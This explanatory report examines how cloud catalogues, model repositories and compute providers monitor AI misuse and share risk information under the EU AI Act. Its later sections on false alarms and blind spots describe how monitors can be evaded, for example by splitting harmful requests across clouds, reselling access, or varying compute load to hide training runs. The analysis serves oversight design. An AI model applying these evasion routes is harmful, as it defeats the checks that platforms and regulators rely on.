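# Cloud and model hosting platforms as intermediaries for AI risk monitoring and information sharing

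## The platforms between AI developers and users

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) get their models from a hosting platform rather than from the company that trained them. A hosting platform is a service through which people obtain or run AI models made by others. Organisations rent access through a cloud catalogue such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, or download a copy from a public site such as Hugging Face.

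A large hosting platform deals with many developers and far more customers, so its staff may notice a pattern of misuse that no single developer could see. They can also reach everyone who uses a faulty model. Researchers and EU policy specialists have begun to ask how much platforms use this position and whether the law should require them to do more. The answers depend heavily on the type of platform.

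### Models, weights and APIs

A modern AI model is software whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called weights, and only to a small degree from rules written by a programmer. The developer trains the model by feeding it data while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights, often billions of them, to improve the output. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further for their own purposes (fine-tuning), without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these are called open-weight models. Publication is hard to reverse because copies spread.

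Other developers keep the weights on a server and let customers use the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends text, and the server runs the model on it and returns only the answer, not the weights.

This difference matters for safety. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, point out that a developer who offers only API access can attach conditions, monitor use and refuse certain uses, and is therefore far more able to manage risk than one who releases the whole model. That account includes only a developer and a customer. When a platform stands between them, it may own the server, which would give it much of the technical power to monitor and refuse uses.

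### Three kinds of platform

One test separates the main kinds of platform: who holds the weights, who runs the model, and with whom the user has a contract.

| Kind of platform | Who holds the weights | Who runs the model | With whom the user has a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed model service (Amazon Bedrock) | The platform | The platform | The platform, often with the developer's licence on top |
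| Model repository (Hugging Face, Civitai) | The platform, then everyone who downloads a copy | The user, on a machine of the user's choice | The platform for use of the site; the uploader for the licence |
| Compute provider | The customer, on rented machines | The customer | The platform, for computing power only |

Amazon Bedrock is a clear example of a managed model service. In *Amazon Bedrock adds support for the latest open-weight models in Asia Pacific* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, describes Bedrock as a fully managed service for other companies' models. The announcement covers open-weight models from DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and others, so customers could also get the weights elsewhere and run the models themselves. Amazon can see only its own customers' use of such a model. Google's catalogue, Model Garden, works in much the same way, with Google Cloud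 deploying the model and serving its answers.

The contract column in the table simplifies the actual arrangements. Microsoft divides its catalogue in two. It sells some models itself, under its own product terms, after evaluating them. The great majority come from partners and the wider community, and Microsoft treats these as "Non-Microsoft Products". When a customer uses one of these through Microsoft's API, Microsoft hosts the model and operates the API, but the developer sets the price and the licence terms, which the customer has to accept. Anthropic's Claude models come with Anthropic's own commercial and data-processing terms, although Microsoft provides customer support. Two customers of the same catalogue can therefore have quite different legal relationships with the developers whose models they use. Customers may also accept a developer's licence without telling the developer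 anything about what they are building.

Microsoft also offers something close to plain computing power. Under its "managed compute" option, the model's weights go onto virtual machines dedicated to the deployment, and the customer pays for processor time. Under the more usual "serverless" option, the customer pays by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. The basis for billing roughly indicates what the platform has to measure, which is hours under managed compute and text under the serverless option. A pure compute provider is further removed from the model, since the customer chooses it and the provider may not even know which one it is.

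*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces model repositories to code-sharing sites, such as SourceForge (1999) and GitHub (2008), and to start-ups that tried to build marketplaces for algorithms. One of these start-ups, Algorithmia, founded in Seattle in 2013, took a fee each time a customer queried a model that somebody else had uploaded. Gorwa and Veale class the whole group as user-generated content platforms, along with video and social media sites. Repositories thus differ from cloud catalogues partly in who decides what goes in, because users fill a repository and the operator moderates what they upload.

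The test classifies individual transactions better than it classifies companies, because one company can act as more than one kind of platform. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, visitors can download a model, try it in the browser, or query it through an API, and they can also publish small demonstration apps that run on the site. Hugging Face is a repository for someone who downloads a model, but it looks much more like a managed service for someone who tries the same model in the browser. The overlap also runs in the other direction, as Microsoft's catalogue includes hundreds of models from Hugging Face.

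### How large the catalogues are

In November 2025 Meyers and colleagues counted over 130 models in Google's catalogue and over 1,700 in Microsoft's. By late November 2026 Microsoft advertised more than 11,000 models and said that developers at over 80,000 enterprises and "digital natives" used Foundry. According to Google Cloud's *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google offers more than 200. (Google launched that platform in 2026 as the successor to Vertex AI, Hodge reported, so earlier literature uses the older name.) Amazon claims "hundreds" of models for Bedrock in AWS's *Models at a glance*, but therest of the page lists roughly 140 entries from 19 developers, including Amazon. Hugging Face has over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million demonstration apps.

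These numbers are hard to compare. Sixteen of the entries on Amazon's list are image tools from a single firm, Stability AI, including separate entries for removing a background and erasing an object. Microsoft's catalogue appears to have grown sixfold in a year, but its technical documentation still gave a figure of just over 1,900 in April 2026, so either the catalogue grew very fast after that or Microsoft changed what it counts. It is safer to compare only orders of magnitude. A team could plausibly examine each of 200 models by hand, but nobody examines a repository of 3 million that way.

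### Supplier, shareholder and rival

The companies that run the big model catalogues also make their own models. Amazon sells its Nova models beside those of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Microsoft's catalogue includes models from its own AI team. Google sells Claude beside Gemini, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.1 as added on 1 September 2026. Some of these companies also own part of their suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

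A cloud company may sell a rival's AI model and also own shares in the rival. If its engineers discover that the model gives dangerous answers under certain conditions, the company might gain from publicity as a competitor but prefer quiet as a seller and shareholder. The developer has a similar difficulty, because reporting a weakness to the platform means reporting it to a competitor. Meyers and colleagues raise a version of this problem, noting that AI firms often trade with each other at one point in the supply chain and compete at another, and conclude that any information sharing has to protect trade secrets. They also think that self-preferencing (a platform favouring its own products) and bundling deserve further study.

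### An invented example

Developer M trains a large language model. Cloud catalogue P runs the model on its own machines and offers it to customers through an API. Software firm S uses that API to build a recruitment-screening tool that reads and ranks job applications. Employer D buys the tool and uses it on its applicants.

M knows how it trained the model, which data it used and how the model performed in tests, but it may never have tested the model on job applications and may not know that S exists. P knows who S is, since S pays P, and it knows which version of M's model S calls and how often. The text of every application that S's tool sends to the model passes through P's machines, but settings and contracts determine what P keeps of that text and whether anybody at P may look at it. P may not have been told that the tool screens job applicants, and it has no reason to have heard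 of D. S knows how its own tool works and who its clients are, but it has to largely trust M's account of the model. D knows its applicants and whom it hired, but it may not know whose model the tool uses.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a follow-up paper for CERRE, describes a chain with the same structure. The firm that builds the final product has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model developer. He adds complications that are common in practice. S might fine-tune M's model on P's machines with data from a specialist supplier, or connect the tool to a database that changes daily. A fault in a ranking could then have any of several sources.

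Suppose M releases a new version of its model that marks down applicants whose CVs mention parental leave. After some months, D might notice that its shortlists contain few mothers, but D sees only its own shortlists and could put the pattern down to chance. S might hear complaints from two or three clients and suspect its own code. Forty other firms call the same version of the model through P, and some of them also rank people. P can list those forty firms in minutes, while M may not be able to list them at all. But P won't know there is anything to warn them about until D, S or M reports the problem or P's own checks detect it.

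How much P knows about S's use of the model depends on the kind of platform. If S had downloaded the weights from a repository, P would have a record of the download, perhaps with an account name, but would learn nothing about later use. If S had rented computing power from P, P would know that the rented machines were busy.

### The roles in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines most of these roles. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and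 others can build it into many different systems. An AI system is the working product, which takes in data and generates predictions, rankings, text or decisions. So M, if it markets the model under its own name, is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, S is the provider of an AI system, and D is the deployer.

S's tool is also a high-risk AI system. That category covers systems for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, and safety components of regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the second group in July 2026. Under the amendment, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and a feature that only adds convenience does not qualify. The National Law Review reports that the amendment also postponed the duties for sensitive uses such as employment until 2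 December 2027. As of December 2026, S has almost a year before those duties bind it.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The parental-leave fault could count as a breach of those obligations, since EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring. But the definition requires harm, or a breach, that has already happened. If P's engineers find the fault in a test before anyone has used the new version to rank an applicant, it is not a serious incident, even though it is well worth passing on.

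### The claim from CERRE

In the simplest case, P neither developed the model nor sells it under its own name, and it does not use S's tool on anyone. The legal role it might hold under the Act is disputed. Meyers and colleagues write that cloud and model platforms are "influential intermediaries that the Act barely contemplates", yet could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information.

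The three authors argue that lawmakers pictured a chain in which each supplier contracts one to one with the next, which does not describe catalogues that carry hundreds of developers' models to thousands of buyers. They find this surprising because platforms are central to other EU digital law, such as the Digital Markets Act, and because a platform could tell a model's users about serious incidents, critical vulnerabilities and available updates. They think it would be strange to regulate a pure repository in the same way as a commercial catalogue.

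The claim has two parts, which need different kinds of evidence. The first, about whether the Act deals with platforms, can be checked against its articles. Gorwa and Veale had reached a related view nearly two years earlier, when they argued that model repositories fell between the EU's platform law and its AI law. Whether platforms could be pivotal depends on what they can see and what they would do with that information. In their section on distribution channels, Meyers and colleagues support this second part mainly with the platforms' market position and the size of their catalogues. They describe no case in which a platform spotted a danger and warned the people it affected. None of their five main recommendations mentions platforms, and the nearest asks industry to build new institutions for sharing information about incidents.

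The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a not-for-profit think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the catalogues that the paper discusses, were among the members that gave the paper "support and/or input", as were the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT and the IT company TCS. CERRE states that the work met its standards of strict academic independence and that the views are the authors' alone. Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com supported Schnurr's follow-up.

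It is not obvious how such support would influence the paper. A cloud company gains little from the suggestion that regulators have overlooked it. It would gain more from the paper's general preference for broad principles, guidance and industry-led schemes over fixed roles with detailed duties, so that preference probably deserves more scepticism than the observation about the gap in the Act.

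## What cloud providers can see of customers' AI use

How much a cloud company's staff learn from the text that passes through its servers depends on what they scan, what they keep and what they have promised customers not to read. Providers' rules on these points changed several times in 2026 and vary between models in the same catalogue.

### One request, step by step

In the invented example, firm S built the recruitment tool and platform P runs the model behind it. P knows at least the company name, payment details and email address on S's account. AWS warns customers that text from tags and name fields may go into billing or diagnostic logs, so an engineer at S who names a project "cv-ranking" has more or less told P what the project is for, without meaning to.

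When S's tool sends a job application to the model, P's systems record metadata, which is data about the request other than its content. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) lists the start time, the client's IP address, the size of the input and the computing resources used. A cloud company needs some of these records anyway because it charges by use.

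The request also carries the prompt, here S's instructions and the text of the application. The model returns the ranking as its output. A model on ordinary hardware can only work on readable text, so P's machines hold the prompt and output in readable form at least until the model has answered. During that time P can run classifiers, which are models that sort text or images by type of harm. Microsoft runs them on the prompts and outputs of the models it sells in Foundry, except audio models such as Whisper. For instance, if a classifier finds violent content above a set severity, a filter can stop the answer. Customers can adjust the thresholds themselves, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off.

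Besides filtering content in real time, Microsoft runs a separate system, abuse monitoring, that looks at a customer's behaviour over time. It scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) raise the score. After flagging something, the system may sample the customer's prompts and outputs for review. By default, another AI model reviews them and the monitoring system doesn't store the text. A Microsoft employee may review them if the automated result is too uncertain or the automated reviewer is unavailable.

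Microsoft's reviewers can access only material that has been flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern. They work from secured workstations, look up individual requests by number, and need a team manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also based there.

If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or close the account if the customer does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or recurring. Like Microsoft, Amazon relies partly on asking customers what they are doing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may email the account holder with questions about how they use the service, and may cut off access if they don't reply or don't comply.

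AWS treats child sexual abuse material more strictly. It scans images for such material and may block the request, review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports, or to another authority. In that guide, AWS mentions outside reporting only for this kind of content.

None of these steps would catch the fault in the invented example, where a new version of the model marks down applicants who mention parental leave. The prompts are ordinary job applications and the outputs are ordinary rankings, so a classifier would find nothing violent or hateful. S is an honest customer with no suspicious pattern of use. Abuse monitoring is meant to detect misuse by customers, so P would need a different kind of check to find faults in the model itself. For example, P could send the new version pairs of CVs that are identical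 except for the mention of leave, without reading any customer's data.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud keep

Amazon's rules changed most in 2026. The June edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* told customers that monitoring was fully automated, that nobody reviewed their text and that Bedrock did not store it. AWS might share "classifier metrics" with a model's developer, but not the text.

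Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, was an exception to those rules. Anthropic required 30-day retention and human review of prompts and outputs, so AWS made customers agree to share this data with Anthropic before using the model. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), data for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS.

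By November AWS had taken over the review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, its own staff may review them, and Anthropic receives none of the text. Customers who chose the old data-sharing setting can keep it and still use these models, but AWS now treats their text the same way and shares none of it with Anthropic. AWS's guides are not quite consistent about how much its staff may read. The abuse-detection guide limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but the retention guide allows review "on any request". The November text also no longer mentions classifier metrics, so it is unclear whether developers still receive them.

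For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, again for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. It keeps no such records for much of the rest of its catalogue, including Claude Opus 4.8, for which it retains nothing whatever setting the customer chooses. Amazon can therefore review a month of past requests to some of its most capable models, but for many others it has to detect misuse as it happens.

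Microsoft applies one set of rules to all the models it sells itself. It does not pass prompts or outputs to OpenAI or the other developers of those models. Its privacy documentation gives no time limit for the text it stores for human review, but *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, by a Microsoft employee (Singh, 2025), puts the period at up to 30 days. Customers with sensitive data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends the storage and the human review. Microsoft offers this only to customers managed by one of its account teams or in an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Automated review may continue under modified monitoring, but Microsoft has cautioned since at least 2025 that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

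Different rules apply to Claude in Foundry because Anthropic, not Microsoft, operates the model there. Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf, even though the computing happens in Microsoft's data centres. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's automatic safeguards can send flagged content to its Trust and Safety team, outside Microsoft's cloud. InfoQ also quoted a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred Claude on Foundry over data handling. A single anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the retreat that followed.

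On Google's cloud, Anthropic also set the terms for Fable 5. Under its policy published in June, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for at least 30 days on every platform, including Google's. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic could keep material for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged it. The table's last column shows these terms, which do not cover Google's monitoring of its own Gemini models.

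| | Amazon Bedrock, November 2026 | Models Microsoft sells in Foundry | Claude Fable 5 on Google's cloud, June 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifiers scan | Inputs and outputs, with rules that vary by model | Prompts and outputs, except for audio models | Prompts and outputs |
| How long the text stays | Up to 30 days for all Fable traffic and for flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models | Up to 30 days for human review, according to Singh | At least 30 days, and up to two years if flagged |
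| Who may read it | AWS staff, for the Fable models | Microsoft staff, after a flag | Anthropic |
| How customers opt out | By choosing a model that needs no retention, or by applying for an exemption | By applying for modified monitoring, if eligible | No general opt-out |
| Does the text reach the developer? | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic has since softened its position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system for Bedrock, Foundry and Google's platform, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that customers can also choose fully automated review and hold their own encryption keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for the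 storage. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention, meaning nobody keeps their text after the model has answered. On Bedrock, that exemption runs until 31 December 2026.

Anthropic wanted to keep the text because, as TechRadar summarised its argument, detecting fraud or a cyberattack can require connecting behaviour across several sessions, users and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) similarly explains that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction individually, while some serious risks may show only across several. Neither company is a neutral source on its own safeguards. But Anthropic held to the argument against the wishes of paying customers, at least for a few months, and simple arithmetic supports it.

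### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose customers send a platform 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 95 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Roughly one alert in a thousand would be real. At one minute per alert, reviewing a single day's alerts would take almost 1,700 hours, or a full working day for more than 200 people.

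These figures are invented, but the problem remains even if they change considerably. A classifier with a tenth as many false alarms would still raise about 105 of them for every real case. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When real cases are very rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces far more false alarms than real detections.

Pooling the alerts by account helps the platform tell abusive accounts from honest ones. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and five of those accounts send 20 harmful requests apiece. An honest account then collects about one false flag a day, while each abusive account collects about 20 flags. If the platform reviews only accounts with ten or more flags in a day, it will find all five abusive accounts almost every time and review an honest one by mistake about once in three months.

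That result is too optimistic because it assumes that false flags fall at random, when in practice they cluster on certain accounts. A company that tests its own computer systems for weaknesses constantly sends prompts that look like an attacker's, and a classifier will repeatedly flag them by mistake. Suppose 50 honest accounts do this kind of work and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their requests. Each of them gets 50 flags, more than the real abusers. Reviewers then have 55 accounts to check, only five of which are abusive, but that is still manageable, unlike 100,000 separate alerts.

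Pooling does little to catch a person who asks one dangerous question and leaves. If the 100 harmful requests came from 100 different accounts, each of those accounts would average about two flags that day, but more than 26,000 innocent accounts would also get two or more by chance.

A platform has to keep some record to pool alerts, but not necessarily the text. It could keep a running count of flags for each account and delete every prompt. OpenAI is trying something in this direction with a system named Private Safety Processing. The customer's data stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer holds. The system looks for patterns across related interactions. It then sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires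 data logs* (2026) reported. But a reviewer can't tell from a count or a signal whether an account belongs to a criminal or to a security company. To find out, the reviewer needs either the text or an honest reply from the customer.

### Usage patterns as a warning sign

Even a perfectly accurate content classifier would miss some misuse, because no single request contains anything wrong. Javadi and colleagues built their 2020 proposal around facial recognition, which cloud companies offered at the time as a ready-made service. Processing one photograph of a face in a crowd is harmless, but hundreds of thousands a day from one customer may mean that somebody is tracking a population.

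They proposed that providers look for patterns of this kind in data they already hold, starting with the transaction records used for billing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for each image or operation, so each company must already have counted them. The proposal also includes the data that a service creates while it handles a request, such as the numerical description of a face, and anything the provider derives from these two sources, such as a model of typical use.

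Their design has two components. An "audit informer" collects and prepares the data, and a "misuse detector" compares it with a set of indicators of behaviour that deserves a closer look. For example, a high rate of requests to a face service may point to large-scale surveillance. Some companies had already acted on similar reasoning without a detector. Microsoft capped the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon limited detection to 100 faces per image.

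Javadi and colleagues presented this as a first exploration of the idea and stressed that an indicator can suggest misuse but not prove it, since an airport and a secret police force might produce the same request rate. They also cautioned that customers may not accept monitoring of commercially sensitive work, and that monitoring may increase a provider's legal liability. Their main argument for monitoring was that providers profit from selling cheap access to powerful AI and are more directly involved in what customers build with it than companies that only rent out servers.

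Like the proposal, Microsoft's current system scores patterns of use and passes the worst to a reviewer. But it relies heavily on its content classifiers' findings, whereas Javadi and colleagues hoped to learn from volume, timing and type of use as well. Their broader approach would suit the recruitment example better. An account that sends thousands of roughly CV-length documents, each with the same instruction to rank the candidate, is probably screening job applicants, and P could infer this without anyone reading an application. P would then know which customers to contact if somebody reported a fault in how the model ranks people. This leaves open whether EU law would let P analyse its customers' data for that purpose.

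### Rented computing power

A company that only rents out machines knows much less about their use because it can observe little more than how busy the processors are. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that even this limited view can help regulators learn about the development of very large models, though not about everyday misuse.

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects its customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information about who used how much computing power, which lets investigators trace an incident to a customer. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their activity matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws the access of customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to a government separately.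 A provider could keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it.

A workload is a job that a customer runs on the rented machines. The verifier's role depends on the workload's type, chiefly whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, and on how much computation it has used. Heim and colleagues believe that providers can probably estimate both from billing records and basic technical data about hardware use, without opening the customer's files.

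The amount is the simpler of the two to estimate. The provider knows how many chips the customer rented, of what kind and for how long. If a customer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the maximum total is about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Real workloads never reach the maximum, so the provider has to multiply by the share of capacity in use. At 40%, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵. If the provider knew only that this share was between 30% and 50%, its estimate would range from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁵, which is accurate enough for a rule based on orders of magnitude. The US executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their case study, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶ operations.

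Patterns of chip activity can indicate whether a customer is training a model or running one. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady level for weeks, and the chips exchange large amounts of data because they are all adjusting the same weights. A model that serves the public usually runs on many smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with its users' daily activity. Newer training methods make the two harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so a training run can spend much of its time generating answers, as a model in ordinary use does.

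Heim and colleagues say providers could likely develop these classification techniques from data they have, but they list resistance to evasion among the problems still to solve. A customer could try to hide a training run by deliberately varying its load or breaking it into pieces. Classification also matters most when customers have a reason to mislead, so a method's accuracy on cooperative customers may overstate its usefulness to a regulator.

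A cloud provider cannot tell which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. It also cannot tell a good use from a bad one. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on eight rented chips to write scam emails looks much the same as a shop that runs the model to answer its customers. Heim and colleagues accept this limit because their proposal concerns the few companies able to build the most advanced models. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, although they think the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services too.

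Heim and colleagues favor involving compute providers partly because far fewer companies can host a very large training run than can offer bank accounts. Each provider also usually serves several AI developers, so a regulator could learn about many developers from a few firms. Some of those firms train large models themselves, however. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's use of its own machines, so that it could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer.

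### Blind spots

When a contract rules out data retention, investigators won't have the record they would want after an incident. The customers who get such contracts tend to be large organisations that the cloud company already knows well. Microsoft requires most of them to have an account team, and AWS decides on exemptions from retention separately for each account and model, together with the model's developer. Knowing the customer makes deliberate abuse by the account holder less likely, but it does little to stop a malicious employee or an attacker who has broken into the organisation's systems.

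Ordinary encryption does not necessarily prevent a cloud provider from inspecting customers' prompts. Microsoft encrypts the data it stores and lets customers hold the key for some of it, but its classifiers still scan each prompt while the service is processing it. Confidential computing also keeps data encrypted in the machine's memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. If all its customers used confidential computing, a compute provider could not inspect their work, though it could still count the chips and hours they used. Heim and colleagues suggest that the technology might still help regulators, because with further research a customer might be able to use it to prove a specific fact about a workload, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else.

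Customers who bring their own model usually leave the monitored part of the service. In Foundry's managed compute option, for example, the customer manages the machines that run the model. Microsoft's content filter covers the models Microsoft sells, but most of the models in its catalogue come from other providers. Microsoft does test some fine-tuned models for harmful answers, though it logs only whether a model passed. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* goes further and describes automated scanning of customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models after customers deploy them. A cloud company can evidently extend its monitoring to a customer's own deployment when it supplies the model and the software that runs it, but it has no such means of monitoring on a bare rented machine.

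Splitting work across several clouds defeats the pooling described earlier. An abuser who sends 20 harmful requests through one account stands out. If the same person sends five through each of four clouds, each platform sees about six flags in a day, below the threshold of ten. A platform could lower its threshold to five, but about 370 honest accounts would then cross it by chance every day. The four platforms could spot the abuser easily if they shared their flags and could tell that the four accounts belonged to one person. Training runs are harder to divide. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in the same place, and while that remains true, monitoring training runs is less vulnerable to this kind of evasion. Heim and colleagues worried more that developers would move to countries with weaker oversight.

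When S resells access it buys from P, P may see all of S's customers as a single account. Suppose S sends a million requests a day on behalf of thousands of users. At the error rate used above, the classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 requests a day, and that number varies by about 30 from day to day. If one abusive user adds 19 correct flags, P can't distinguish the increase from normal variation. P could find that user only if S labeled its requests by user, which S may not want to do because it would show P how many customers it has.

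Theft produces a similar effect without the reseller's knowledge. CraftedSignal's *Amazon Bedrock*, a feed of security alerts, describes attackers who use stolen AWS access keys to run expensive models at the victim's cost, a practice known as LLMjacking. It gives no figures for how often this happens. In these cases, the account has the victim's name and payment details. If AWS notices the abuse and emails its questions, the victim receives them and may learn of the break-in that way.

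## How model repositories screen and moderate uploads

Model repositories mostly handle files, while cloud services handle requests. When someone uploads a model to Hugging Face or Civitai, staff can examine its files, name, tags and model card, which is the uploader's description of the model and its purpose. They can also count downloads and read users' comments. If uploaders name the model they started from, staff can trace modified versions back to the original. These versions accumulate quickly. Black Forest Labs released the image generator Flux in August 2024, and by early 2025 Hugging Face had over 3,000 variants of it, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

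Repository staff learn nothing about how people use a model after downloading it. They can learn how people use demos, because those run on the repository's own machines.

Software can scan a file for malicious code when a user uploads it. After that, moderation depends heavily on complaints. Most of the disputes in Gorwa and Veale's case studies of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai began when users, companies or governments objected to something already online. Staff then review the model and may add a warning, restrict access, switch off the demo or remove it.

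### Scanning for malicious code

Many Python developers save models in the pickle format, which can hold code as well as weights, and opening a pickle file can run that code. An attacker can upload what looks like an ordinary model and take control of any computer that loads it. Some formats, such as SafeTensors, hold only weights, which avoids this problem.

Hugging Face's built-in check uses PickleScan, a tool that reads a pickle file without running it and looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Ali and Case (2026) argue in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that such lists work poorly, because attackers can use functions that aren't listed and harmless models sometimes use functions that are. Their tool, ModelShield, loads each model in a separate process, runs it on an artificial input where necessary, and records its requests to the operating system. It reports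 a model only if the model does something harmful, such as sending data about the computer to an outsider.

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models that users uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, including 105,000 from Hugging Face and the rest from ModelScope and Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned from that site. They class only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and the names of many of the others suggest they were researchers' tests. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times before ModelShield detected it.

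PickleScan caught 56% of the 41 models that ModelShield had found, and the best of the other file scanners caught 93%. The comparison favors ModelShield because it includes only models that ModelShield had found. Ali and Case acknowledge that their tool misses malicious code that stays inactive during the test, and they recommend using it alongside file scanners. They also cite an earlier study in which Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, about one in 7,700. The higher rate in 2026 is weak evidence that malware is spreading, because the two teams used different methods.

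False alarms are a problem here too. In an earlier attempt to detect malicious models by their behaviour, 84% of the alarms were false. Another team let models call only approved functions, which blocked the attacks in its tests but also stopped 20% of harmless models from loading. Speed is less of an obstacle. The Hugging Face sample works out to 2,500 uploads a day. At ModelShield's median time of 12.3 seconds per model, one machine could check that many in under nine hours, although some models take much longer.

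Software can check for malware automatically because the harm happens when the file runs, but repositories have had the most trouble with disputes over models that are safe to open.

### GPT-4chan

In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open-weight language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and extremism. He named the result GPT-4chan and used it to run a bot that posted over 30,000 times on the same board. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser.

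Complaints soon appeared on the model's discussion page. A graduate student had tried the demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply consisted only of a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several prominent researchers argued that the model was very likely to cause harm and that Kilcher's experiment on 4chan's users was unethical.

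Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion. He called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but was willing to leave the model online if Kilcher added clearer warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. Those changes would have deterred casual visitors while still letting researchers download the model.

Hugging Face's staff eventually blocked all access to the model. One of them explained on the forum that they couldn't find a licence or access gate that would ensure people used it only for research. They kept the model's page and the discussion public.

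Hugging Face had no content policy at the time. Its terms of service, about a year old, allowed it to remove anything at its sole discretion, but it had published no standard for when to do so. It introduced a policy that August with guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback. The company did not publish a list of restricted content that also covered models until June 2023.

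### Why inspecting the file is not enough

Gorwa and Veale attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that a model can contain content and is also a tool.

Researchers have found that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data, some of which a user can recover with the right prompt. If a model easily reproduces an illegal text or image, hosting the model is much like hosting that material in a compressed file. A model can also produce things that weren't in its training data in that form, such as a real person's voice singing a new song, or a profile of someone pieced together from scattered facts. Repository staff often can't see the training data, and even if they could, they might not discover the problem until people were using the model.

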